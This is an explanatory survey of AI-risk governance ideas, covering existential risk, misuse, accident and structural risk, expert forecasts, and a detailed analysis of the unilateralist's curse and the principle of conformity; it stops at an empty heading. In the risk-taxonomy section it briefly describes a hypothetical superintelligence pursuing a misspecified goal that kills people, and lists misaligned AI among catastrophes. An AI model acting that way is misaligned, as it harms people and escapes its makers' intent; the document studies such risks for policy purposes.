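# Policy options for reducing catastrophic risk from advanced AI, and the concepts used to assess them

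## Advanced AI and catastrophic risk as a policy problem in 2019

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Nobody had built such a system in 2019, and most researchers in the field expected one to take decades. A small group of academics, companies and officials thought it could cause harm on the scale of civilization, so they had begun to ask what governments and developers should do beforehand. Their proposals ranged from keeping some research unpublished to creating a world government.

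The technology went by many names, with slightly different meanings. A later literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, lists a dozen, of which "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is the most familiar. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018) used "advanced AI" loosely for systems substantially more capable and more dangerous than those of 2018, and "transformative AI" for advanced AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn 2020) uses "superintelligence", the most demanding term, for a general AI that greatly outstrips human cognitive capacities.

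### Catastrophe, extinction and who bears the risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of civilization, up to and including extinction. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the narrower term "existential risk", which *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) applies to outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A permanent worldwide tyranny would qualify even if most people survived it, whereas a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not, because humanity could recover. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually in any case, so the definition needs to specify *premature* extinction.

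*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) supports giving priority to preventing extinction by estimating how many future lives are at stake. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time, and Earth stays habitable for a billion years, then about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length lie ahead. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10<sup>-8</sup>) is then worth a hundred million lives in expectation. The result depends on counting possible future lives as fully as existing ones, which many people refuse to do. Dafoe used the same estimate in a 2017 talk, but told the audience not to take the numbers too seriously and called them thinking heuristics.

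A risk externality is a risk that one actor's activity imposes on others who neither chose it nor are compensated for bearing it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would still share the risk from superintelligence. A firm that weighs only its own profits and losses ignores the risk to her. Dafoe describes every catastrophic risk from AI as an externality of this kind, and a difficult one because the harm would extend across borders and generations.

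Externalities are harder to deal with when the actors who create them also compete. A collective action problem is a situation in which everyone would do better if all cooperated, yet each does better by not cooperating. Suppose ten developers each decide whether to skip a costly safety test. Skipping saves a developer 2 units but adds a danger that harms all ten, including that developer, by half a unit each. Each therefore gains 1.5 units by skipping, whatever the others do. When all ten skip, each saves 2 units, loses 5, and ends up 3 units worse off than if all had tested. The developers are neither malicious nor confused, so appeals to conscience will not help much, but a law, a penalty or a binding agreement might. Safety from extinction has the same structure on a larger scale. Bostrom points out that even a large nation that pays for it captures only a small part of the benefit, and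 the future people who would gain most cannot pay anything.

### Misuse, accident and structure

Analysts in 2019 usually sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that these two categories left out a good deal, and added a third, structural risk.

Misuse means using AI to do harm, for instance with fabricated video or a drone that recognizes its own targets. In an accident, a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. A catastrophic accident would involve a very capable system with a badly chosen goal. In Bostrom's early example, a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. It does this because it optimizes hard for a wrongly specified goal, and it need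 not be conscious or hostile. Researchers call the task of preventing this the alignment problem.

Structural risk comes from the way a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent account, which historians still dispute, this helped turn largely defensive decisions into a world war, even though the trains ran as designed. AI could create a similar risk by weakening nuclear deterrence, which holds only while each side can expect to have weapons left after an enemy's first strike. If AI made it possible to track submarines and mobile missiles, a frightened state would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, and the resulting war might not involve any AI systems.

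Structural pressures can also cause what looks like an accident. A self-driving car that Uber was testing killed someone in early 2018, and commentators at first blamed its brittle vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, at a time when a new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the whole unit.

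The practical test is whether one person behaving differently would have removed most of the danger. If so, the usual remedies fit: restricting access, punishing offenders, and training better engineers. If somebody else under the same pressures would soon have done the same thing, the remedy has to change those pressures, which normally takes several parties acting together. Legislatures and courts can do this within a country, but countries have no authority above them.

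The categories overlap, as the Uber case makes obvious, and a later explainer, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, concedes that a class of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. So it is probably best to treat structure as a question to put to every scenario. Dafoe's own list of catastrophes shows why the question is worth putting. It has four entries:

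- rulers who use lie detection, surveillance and autonomous weapons to make a dictatorship permanent
- war between great powers, through a preventive attack or an escalation too fast for humans to manage
- superhuman AI whose goals do not match human values
- a gradual loss of values, as competition forces everyone to give up what they care about in exchange for power

A dictatorship that relies on advanced AI fits the category of misuse well enough, but a gradual loss of values involves no culprit or malfunction. Dafoe thought misaligned AI was much more likely if laboratories or countries were racing, because safety work takes time.

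### The people and their agenda

The field was very small in 2019. Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, partly to study existential risk, as the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* page notes. The institute's Governance of AI program, led by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, was the main academic home for policy work. Cambridge had the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Berkeley had the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which both focused more on technical questions than political ones. Among companies, OpenAI in San Francisco and DeepMind in London, which was owned by Google's parent company, took the subject most seriously. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had already publicly warned of a harmful race in which developers would cut corners on safety.

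These groups shared staff, funders and assumptions. OpenAI, for example, gave institutional support to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article. People who assessed a proposal in 2019 were often colleagues of those who had made it, which is a reason for some caution about their agreement. Governments had also begun to act, with nearly twenty national AI plans and a new National Security Commission on AI in the United States.

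Dafoe's agenda of August 2018 gave the field its outline. It distinguishes AI safety, which deals with how to build AI, from AI governance, which deals with the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use it. Dafoe imagines that a year later a leading laboratory concludes that a big push of 6 to 24 months would give it superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking, persuasion, strategy or AI research itself. The scenario raises the questions of what the laboratory should do and what governments should have prepared.

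The agenda divides the work into three parts and compares it to founding a city. Research on the technical landscape covers what AI will be able to do, when, and how expensive safety will be, which is like finding out the price and strength of steel. Research on AI politics is like studying the developers and residents, who want different things and can hurt one another. Research on ideal governance is like drawing the master plan that they might all accept. The agenda contains many questions, but Dafoe deliberately did not advise the field on which to take first.

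### What researchers expected

The AI achievements that impressed people at the time were narrow. In his 2017 talk, Dafoe mentioned programs that classified images better than humans, a DeepMind system that learned Atari games from the pixels on the screen in about a day, and AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after playing roughly ten million games against itself. By early 2019, the best language models could continue a prompt for a few paragraphs of passable prose.

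Nearly everyone discussing how far off advanced AI was cited one survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). Of the 1,634 researchers invited, all of whom had published at the two leading machine-learning conferences of 2015, 352 responded. They estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their pooled answers, from mid-2016, put a 10 percent chance on this happening by 2025 and a 50 percent chance by 2061. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that the long-run effect on humanity would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. If one reads that as extinction, a 5 percent chance means about 385 million expected deaths among the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, not counting future generations.

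These figures deserve little weight as predictions of dates. When Grace and colleagues asked some respondents a logically similar question, when machines could take over every occupation, the midpoint was 122 years instead of 45. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected the original milestone in 30 years, while those from North America expected it in 74. Dafoe warned that nobody knew whether the respondents' probabilities were well calibrated, and that being an expert in building AI does not make someone an expert in forecasting it.

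Still, a later survey found a similar picture. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 296 researchers, most of them in late 2019, about a somewhat easier milestone (machines better than the median paid human at over 90 percent of economically relevant tasks). The respondents gave a 50 percent chance of reaching it by 2060, and their median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent. People like Dafoe were concerned mostly by the chance that advanced AI would arrive much earlier. A one-in-ten chance within a decade is enough to justify preparing, even for someone who thinks 2060 is the likelier date.

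The 2019 picture is now out of date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that researchers in the 2023 round of Grace's survey brought the even-odds date forward to 2047. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), by May 2026 Anthropic's Mythos could complete software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, succeeding 80 percent of the time. That spring, the median expert on the institute's panel gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on nearly all non-physical work. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave even odds of it happening by 2050.

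### Proposals without precedents

The proposals fall into five groups. Developers can withhold dangerous research, or release a model in steps while they watch for misuse. They can also cooperate so that none has to neglect safety to keep up. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) explores this remedy. National governments can set standards, require licences and make developers liable for harm. States can agree on limits and inspect one another or, in the most far-reaching proposals, put the technology under a single international body. Firms or governments can commit in advance to share the gains, which compensates bystanders such as the girl in Azerbaijan and makes winning a race less valuable. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy had surveyed many such responses some years earlier.

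Choosing among the policy options was difficult because no AI catastrophe had ever happened, and the worst kind would leave no one to study it. An official comparing two designs for a road junction, by contrast, can count the crashes at each. Bostrom had argued in 2002 that trial and error cannot work when the first error is final. Dafoe made the same point about war. The two world wars account for most of the war deaths in the historical record, and extrapolating from that record suggests that most of the expected harm lies in wars that would kill a billion people or more, of which there are no examples to study.

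Humanity's long survival is good evidence that the risk from asteroids and volcanoes is low, because people have lived with them for hundreds of thousands of years, but it is hardly any evidence about machines that nobody has built. Calculations that show a low risk are also less reassuring than they look because, as Bostrom argues, they may be wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the true chance is one in a hundred. The possibility of a mistake then adds a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate.

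With no past AI catastrophes to study, people assessing the risk in 2019 reasoned from the structure of the situation: how many actors could cause the outcome alone, what each would gain by hurrying, and who would be harmed if it went wrong. Their concepts summarized such structures. The vulnerable world hypothesis, for example, concerns what happens if some future invention makes mass destruction easy. This kind of reasoning can go badly wrong, since events will not correct it in time. Bostrom also warned that speculation about unprecedented threats can serve as an excuse for aggression, oppressive security bureaucracies and restrictions on civil liberties, and that precautions taken in that spirit could increase the risk overall.

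## The unilateralist's curse

In a unilateralist situation, any single member of a group can bring about or block an outcome for everybody, whatever the other members want. The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of well-meaning people in such a situation to act too often, because the person with the most optimistic estimate of the action's value decides for all of them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this happens without assuming that anybody is selfish or reckless.

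In one hypothetical case, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help people develop defences, but it could also help somebody build a biological weapon. Most of the group think the risk is too great, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. In another, each of the world's twenty most technologically advanced countries can cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth estimates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, and the average global temperature drops by almost one degree.

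The dissenters in these stories mean well. They consider the same question as everyone else but reach a different answer, and only their answer has any effect.

The clearest real disaster on the list is the introduction of European rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done this in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported a dozen or two wild rabbits from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

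Two other cases concern nuclear weapons. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he resolved to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Forty years later, staff at the *Progressive* magazine worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it. Perhaps four governments knew the mechanism at the time, and all of them kept it secret. The staff believed that secrecy was shielding nuclear policy from public scrutiny.

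These cases fit the definition of the curse better than they fit its explanation. Austin wanted some hunting and was not acting for the common good, and other landowners may never have considered the question. Governments have selfish reasons for keeping weapons secret. Bostrom and colleagues also think it may be too soon to say whether the two nuclear disclosures were mistakes. The history therefore shows that one actor can be enough to bring about an outcome, but the claim that honest actors will err on the side of action rests on arithmetic.

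### The model

Suppose N agents are considering the same initiative, and its true value to the world is V. If V is negative, nobody should go ahead. No agent knows V, but each has an estimate equal to V plus a random error d, and the errors are independent across agents. Each agent goes ahead if their own estimate is positive.

An agent therefore goes ahead when V + d is above zero, that is, when d is larger than −V. Write F(x) for the chance that an error is no larger than x. Then each agent refrains with probability F(−V), and all N refrain with probability F(−V) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one goes ahead is whatever remains:

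P = 1 − F(−V)<sup>N</sup>

F(−V) is smaller than one, so its powers shrink as N grows, and P climbs towards certainty.

Suppose five developers have each built a similar AI model and must decide whether to publish it, as OpenAI had to with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. Suppose also that publication is a mistake, with V = −1, and that the errors follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The harm is then about as large as a typical error in judging it. F(1) is 0.841, so each developer has an 84 percent chance of deciding correctly. But the chance that all five decide correctly is 0.841<sup>5</sup>, or 42 percent, so there is a 58 percent chance that at least one publishes.

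The table shows how the chance that at least one developer publishes depends on the size of the group and the correlation between the developers' errors.

| Developers able to publish | Independent errors | Errors with correlation 0.5 | Identical errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 4 | 50% | 37% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% | 16% |
| 20 | 97% | 65% | 16% |

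The result doesn't depend on normally distributed errors. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* gives a toy example in which ten organizations each have a 90 percent chance of judging a tricky intervention correctly. If they judge independently, all ten will be right only 35 percent of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup>), so there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will back a harmful intervention.

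In the model, the chance of release depends on how large the harm is relative to the developers' errors in judging it. If those errors were half as large, the same harm would be two standard deviations instead of one, and the chance that at least one of five developers publishes would fall from 58 percent to 11 percent. With twenty developers and these smaller errors, it would still be 37 percent.

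Moderately harmful projects produce the greatest expected loss (the harm times the chance that somebody acts), because nearly everyone recognizes a terrible project and a slightly bad one does little damage. With five agents, the expected loss is greatest when the project's true value, V, is about −1. The loss there is 0.58, compared with 0.16 for a single agent. A larger group is more likely to carry out a harmful project, and its expected loss peaks at a more harmful one. With twenty agents, the peak is 1.14, at a V of about −1.4.

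For outright catastrophes, the chance of a mistaken go-ahead depends heavily on how often people make very large errors. At V = −3, twenty agents have less than a 3 percent chance of producing a mistaken go-ahead if their errors follow a bell curve, in which very large errors are extremely rare. The chance is 13 percent under a distribution with the same standard deviation but fatter tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom). Nobody has a track record of judging AI catastrophes that would show which distribution is closer to the truth.

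Extra agents do no harm when the initiative is good. If V is +1, a single agent goes ahead 84 percent of the time, and at least one agent in a group of five almost always does. Adding agents makes action more likely whether the initiative is good or bad.

The problem is smaller when an action can be undone, but it remains. Bostrom and colleagues note that people will still waste resources reversing mistakes, that the damage may come before anyone notices it, and that agents who disagree may waste effort repeatedly doing and undoing the action. When nobody can undo the action, as with a published recipe, reconsidering it over time raises the risk in the same way as adding more agents, because a decision to wait can be revisited but a decision to publish is permanent. Five developers who reconsider every year for four years, making independent errors each time, face the same overall risk as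 the twenty in the table.

### When the errors are correlated

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the developers' errors are independent. If all the developers make exactly the same error, they all publish or all refrain, so the chance of publication is 16 percent however many there are, and there is no curse. The middle column of the table shows an intermediate case, in which half of the variance in each developer's error comes from a shared source. The curse is then weaker, but it still grows with the size of the group.

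AI developers' errors are probably only partly independent. Their researchers read the same papers, use similar tests and move between the same few employers, so they are likely to overlook the same things. But the developers differ in their commercial positions and private information, and they hold quite different views about misuse. Anyone who quotes the 97 percent figure for twenty developers is assuming that their errors are fully independent.

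Correlated errors carry their own risk, because they can make everyone wrong at once. The table also assumes that the developers are unbiased, meaning that they overestimate and underestimate the value of publication equally often. If enthusiasm about the technology led each of them to overrate publication by one unit, on top of their independent errors, each would have an even chance of publishing. The chance that at least one of five does so would then rise from 58 to 97 percent. Removing the bias would only bring it back down to 58 percent, because the curse is a separate problem.

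### When any one agent can block

The same arithmetic applies in reverse when an initiative needs everyone's consent. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse myth of Baldr, whom the goddess of the underworld agrees to release if everything in the world sheds a tear for him. Only one giantess refuses, so Baldr stays in the underworld. A treaty that takes effect only when every signatory ratifies it can be blocked in the same way.

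Suppose five countries can each veto a beneficial proposal, one with a true value of V = +1. Each country vetoes it if its own estimate of V is negative, which happens 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one vetoes is 58 percent, the same as before. The outcome now depends on the most pessimistic estimate, so the group does too little instead of too much.

Five members of the United Nations Security Council have vetoes. In the early years, the Soviet Union used its veto to keep new countries out of the organization. More recently, the United States has blocked resolutions criticizing Israel, and Russia and China have blocked resolutions on the war in Syria. Bostrom and colleagues accept that national interest explains many of these votes, but governments usually defend a veto by appealing to the common good. In 2011, for instance, the United States vetoed a resolution on Israeli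 settlements, arguing that it would impede peace talks. In the model, good proposals would often fail even if every such defence were sincere.

Requiring unanimity to stop unilateral action can also block beneficial actions. If five developers could publish only when all five agreed, a harmful release (V = −1) would go ahead about once in ten thousand times, but a beneficial one (V = +1) only 42 percent of the time. Any AI agreement that needs the signature of every major power faces the same difficulty.

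### How the curse differs from similar problems

The unilateralist's curse most closely resembles the winner's curse in auctions. Suppose an oil field is worth 100 to any buyer, and five companies estimate its value with independent errors of around 10. If each bids its own estimate, the winning bid will average about 112, because the company that overestimates most wins. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) draws attention to the other bidders' valuations, which were evidently all lower than the price the winner paid. The two curses differ in that a bidder seeks a bargain for itself and loses its own money if it is wrong, while a unilateralist wants to benefit everyone but harms everyone if mistaken.

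Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) shows that if each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong, and they err independently, a majority is more likely to be right than one member alone, and larger groups do better still. The five developers in the example satisfy these conditions. A majority of them would wrongly favour publication only 3 percent of the time, yet there is a 58 percent chance that at least one of them publishes. Averaging their estimates would cancel out some of the errors, but publication depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be too high. When the true value is −1, the highest of five estimates is on average slightly above zero, at 0.16, and the highest of twenty is on average 0.87.

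*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* observes that people often mistake the curse for a collective action problem. The standard example of a collective action problem is the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by adding one more animal to a shared pasture and together they ruin it. The ten developers who each gain by skipping a safety test are in the same position. They already know what would be best for the group, so better information wouldn't solve the problem, but it would disappear if they all became altruists. In the unilateralist's curse, the agents are already altruists, and the problem would disappear if they all learned the true value of V.

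In a race between selfish rivals, each developer gives up safety in order to finish first. The model of the unilateralist's curse does not include this incentive. It assumes that the initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it, so nobody gains by hurrying.

Real decisions about AI often combine these problems, and the combination is worse than the curse alone. Suppose each of the five developers expects a private benefit of 0.5 from publishing and adds it to its estimate of the effect on the world. Each will then publish whenever that estimate is above −0.5. The chance that any one developer publishes rises from 16 to 31 percent, and the chance that at least one does rises from 58 to 84 percent. A fairly small private benefit has a large effect because it has to sway only one developer.

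### Experiments

In the model, each agent acts on their own estimate without considering what the others know. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether real people behave this way in eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. In every study, the people who could impose a risky event on the group shared a goal but had different information about whether the event would serve it. The paper gives the synthesis of horsepox as a real example. One team made the virus's genome and published it, although other researchers might have held back because of the danger of misuse.

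In some of the experiments, professionals considered scenarios involving decisions of this kind. They included elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges. In other experiments, members of the public played games for money. Across the studies, people often imposed an event when it looked only slightly better than the alternative on the information they had, even though others might know more. They usually imposed too often, as the model predicts. But Lewis and colleagues also found that people dislike being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad outcome, and sometimes declined to impose events that looked desirable to them.

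One of the games shows how both tendencies work. Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a simulation written in 2025 for a course at the Santa Fe Institute, reconstructs it. One of two boxes, A or B, chosen at random, contains a prize for the group. The group opens box A unless at least one player imposes box B. Each player privately receives a hint pointing to one of the boxes, with a strength between 51 and 100, which is the percentage chance that the hint is correct. Players commit beforehand to a threshold and impose box B only if they receive a hint for B that is at least that strong.

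A player alone should follow any hint, since even a weak one beats a coin toss. In a group, a player's choice matters only if nobody else has imposed B, and the fact that the others held back is evidence for A. With two players, the best threshold for imposing B is exactly two thirds. A hint of that strength makes B twice as likely as A. But if the other player uses the same threshold, that player will hold back in 8 cases out of 9 when the prize is in A and only 4 out of 9 when it is in B. The other player's holding back therefore doubles the odds of A, which cancels out the hint. Each additional player who holds back is further evidence for A, so the best threshold rises with the size of the group.

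Real players hardly adjusted. The next table uses the formulas that Baldava fitted to Lewis and colleagues' data, so the thresholds are approximate. The percentages in brackets show how often a group would open the right box if every member used that threshold.

| Players | Threshold used, prize of 1 cent | Threshold used, prize of 1 dollar | Best threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 76 (82%) | 80 (81%) | 75 (82%) |
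| 10 | 76 (77%) | 80 (83%) | 90 (89%) |
| 50 | 77 (53%) | 81 (59%) | 97 (96%) |

A group of fifty has far more information than a group of three, and with the best threshold it would almost always find the prize. With the thresholds people chose, it does little better than a coin toss when the prize is a cent. In a group that large, somebody nearly always has a strong hint for B, and the hint is often misleading. If ten players use a threshold of 76, and one gets a hint of exactly 76 percent for B when the other nine have held back, the chance that B is the right box is about 4 percent.

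The bracketed figures for real players are, if anything, too optimistic, because individual thresholds varied considerably (Baldava uses a standard deviation of 13.5 points) and the least cautious member has the most influence in a game like this. The curse can therefore arise from differences in caution as well as judgment.

The dollar column shows the effect of higher stakes. The best threshold depends only on the probabilities, so a player who wanted the best odds would use the same one for a cent and for a dollar, but people raised theirs by about four points. This fits Lewis and colleagues' explanation that people become more reluctant to impose when they could be the only one to blame for an important loss, though people may also just think harder when a dollar is at stake. Other research has also described the wish for company in a risky decision. *Joining a group diverts regret and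 responsibility away from the individual* gives the example of a doctor who records that colleagues confirmed a diagnosis, and is then better protected against both regret and a malpractice charge. Someone who imposes an outcome alone doesn't have this protection.

Aversion to responsibility helps less as the group grows. With three players and a dollar at stake, it slightly more than offsets the curse. With ten players it offsets about half of the shortfall in correct choices, and with fifty it offsets very little. Lewis and colleagues likewise found that it reduced excessive imposing when only a few people could impose and they knew the stakes were high.

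The leading AI developers are few and the stakes are very high, which is the favourable case. However, there are reasons to doubt that the aversion to sole responsibility will restrain them much. Launching a product is very different from playing an online game for a dollar, and a developer who releases a successful model gets the credit for it. Because the aversion is to *sole* responsibility, it probably weakens once a developer believes that a competitor will release something similar within a few months. It also makes people hesitate over beneficial actions as well as harmful ones, which is why, in groups of three, the more cautious players did slightly worse than those playing for a cent.

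## Deferring to the group: the principle of conformity and its critics

Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity as a remedy for the unilateralist's curse. It applies to people in a unilateralist situation who are acting for the common good. They should become less willing to act alone, or to block others alone, just enough that if everyone did the same, the group could expect neither too many initiatives nor too few. A rule against ever acting alone would not satisfy the principle, because it would stop good initiatives along with bad ones.

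The principle sets a target but doesn't specify how to reach it. People can share what they know and try to agree. They can each adjust their own estimate, because the most optimistic estimate determines the outcome. Or they can leave the decision to the group and go along with it even if they still think it is wrong.

### Sharing information

In the model, sharing information works best. If the five developers from the previous section average their estimates of a release with a true value of −1 and act on the result, the release goes ahead about 1 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent if each acts alone.

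In practice, the developers may not know who else has the same capability. Consultation can itself be dangerous, since a scientist who asks a hundred colleagues whether to reveal how a virus becomes airborne has already largely revealed it. And people often still disagree about whether a project is worth the risk after reading the same documents and discussing them at length.

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if rational agents start from identical beliefs, and their conclusions are common knowledge among them, those conclusions must be the same. Bostrom and colleagues do not rely on this result because real people start from different beliefs.

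### Adjusting for being the most optimistic

The second route requires no communication. As in the game with the two boxes, a developer's decision matters only if all the others hold back, so it should estimate the value of the release on that assumption. If the others held back, their estimates were probably low, which is a reason for the developer to lower its own. Experienced bidders at auctions do something similar when they bid less than they think an item is worth.

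To find out how large the adjustment should be, Bostrom and colleagues add an assumption about the initiatives themselves. Their true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors in judging them are the same size. An agent who is alone should then act on any positive estimate. With N agents, the best threshold T is the estimate at which an agent who turns out to be decisive would be indifferent:

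E[V | own estimate = T, the other N − 1 estimates below T] = 0

For two agents, the threshold T is 0.54. An agent with an estimate of exactly 0.54 should first halve it, to 0.27, because errors vary as much as true values do and about half of any high estimate is error. If the other agent has held back, that agent's estimate must have been below 0.54, which lowers the expected value from 0.27 to zero. The threshold is 1 for four agents and about 1.13 for five.

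Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that the best strategy identical agents can share without communicating is also an equilibrium. No agent could improve the outcome by departing from it alone, so an altruist who understands the situation has no reason to cheat. Armstrong also thought it plausible that the agents would do even better if they could take on different roles.

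Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people could use this approach. It requires an estimate of how many others could act and how they reason, and the value of a real initiative rarely comes as a single number.

### Leaving the decision to the group

The slogan for the third route is "comply in action, defy in thought". Bostrom and colleagues begin with a deliberately silly version, in which the tallest person able to undertake the initiative decides and everyone else refrains. This removes the curse because only one person's estimate counts, but it leaves the decision subject to that person's biases.

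The table compares the rules for five developers under the assumptions above. Because the true values are −1 and +1, the first two columns also give the expected loss and the expected gain. The last column gives the average result over initiatives of every value, as a share of what an all-knowing decision-maker would achieve.

| Rule | Harmful release goes ahead (V = −1) | Beneficial release goes ahead (V = +1) | Share of best possible payoff |
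| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | nearly 100% | 53% |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 84% | 71% |
| Each uses a threshold of 1.13 | 8% | 95% | 83% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% | 88% |
| All act on the average estimate | 1% | 99% | 91% |

Letting one designated developer decide for all five is much better than leaving each free to act on its own judgment. A majority vote does nearly as well as pooling all the information, and one extremely optimistic developer cannot decide the outcome alone.

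Bostrom and colleagues prefer that people defer to laws and customs where suitable ones exist, because people already accept them. For instance, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information after two studies that some people thought could help bioweapons developers. How well deference works depends on the institution. A regulator whose judgement is no better than a single developer's would perform like the tallest developer in the table. National laws also don't solve the problem between countries, because the country with the most favourable view of a technology is the most likely to permit it.

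People can create an institution where none exists. In mid-1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

If a real vote is impossible, Bostrom and colleagues suggest imagining one and acting only if a majority would be in favour. An imagined vote works as well as a real one for a developer who can predict the others' views accurately. In Bostrom and colleagues' own model, however, it has no effect on a developer without that knowledge. If such a developer's estimate is positive, it should expect the others' estimates to be positive too, because its own is the best evidence it has about them, so it will always imagine winning the vote. Bostrom and colleagues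 partly concede this when they say that the rule restrains optimists who realize that they are optimists.

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, defends deferring to a group that one believes to be mistaken by drawing a parallel with the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority. Raz held that an authority is legitimate if people do what they have reason to do more reliably by obeying it than by judging each case for themselves. Similarly, well-meaning people in a unilateralist situation usually serve the common good better by deferring.

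### Who gets a vote

A vote among only those able to act is the easiest to organize, but it may be unfair. If two of three capable agents favour a project that would affect millions of people, their majority is a weak mandate when nearly all of those people think the project harmful.

It may also be misleading, because people who think a technology is harmful tend not to develop it. Suppose twenty developers consider building a capability with a true value of −1, and only those with positive estimates build it. On average about three will, and all three will vote to release it, while the seventeen who correctly judged it harmful will have no vote.

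Widening the vote to include outsiders is difficult because they can't judge whether to publish a secret without learning it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the experts instead imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew the secret, but this relies on the imagination of people who may already have made up their minds.

A group may also have reason to exclude some of those who can act. Suppose five countries can cool the planet, and four agree to abide by a vote. The fifth wants to vote too, but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Letting it vote would give it influence over the others without requiring it to give up anything. Bostrom and colleagues don't settle who should get a vote, which is a serious gap because membership often decides the outcome.

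### Galileo, the cartel and the whistleblower

The principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. Bostrom and colleagues called this implication embarrassing in 2013. Their 2016 version leaves out Galileo but keeps the general objection that much progress has come from dissidents whose contemporaries would have stopped them.

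Defenders of the principle of conformity reply that people may remember successful unilateral acts better than failed ones. This is possible but hard to check, because nobody has an unbiased list of such acts. They also reply that past societies were so deferential that the unilateralist's curse happened to push them closer to the right amount of independence. If so, the principle would have done harm in Galileo's time but could still do good today, when scientists win prizes for being first.

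The 2013 version also considers luck. A gambler can win one irrational bet but is very unlikely to win thousands in a row. But if the historical cases all amounted to one large bet on the benefits of science, a single piece of luck could explain the whole record.

If the record reflects luck, people should adopt the principle now, but if it reflects an excess of deference that still exists, removing the curse alone could make matters worse. AI developers probably show little excess deference when they consider a release, because investors, customers and their own researchers all want to see the product.

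A second objection is that the principle helps groups that are already powerful. The 2013 version uses the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by leaving. Society is better off if each boss leaves whenever he likes, but if the bosses believed they were serving the common good, following the principle would keep them in the cartel. The 2016 version omits this example, but the worry applies to AI, since a few companies that agree to withhold a capability from others may also be protecting their market.

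Daniel Ellsberg's case raises the same problem. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the others with access to the documents presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, so an imagined vote among them would have gone against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that he could have imagined a wider electorate, including the American public. That would permit Ellsberg's leak, but it also lets any would-be leaker choose an electorate that agrees with him. A better reply is that many of those who kept quiet had taken part in the policy that the papers exposed. They had their own reasons for secrecy, so their silence was poor evidence that leaking would harm the common good.

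### Critics from outside

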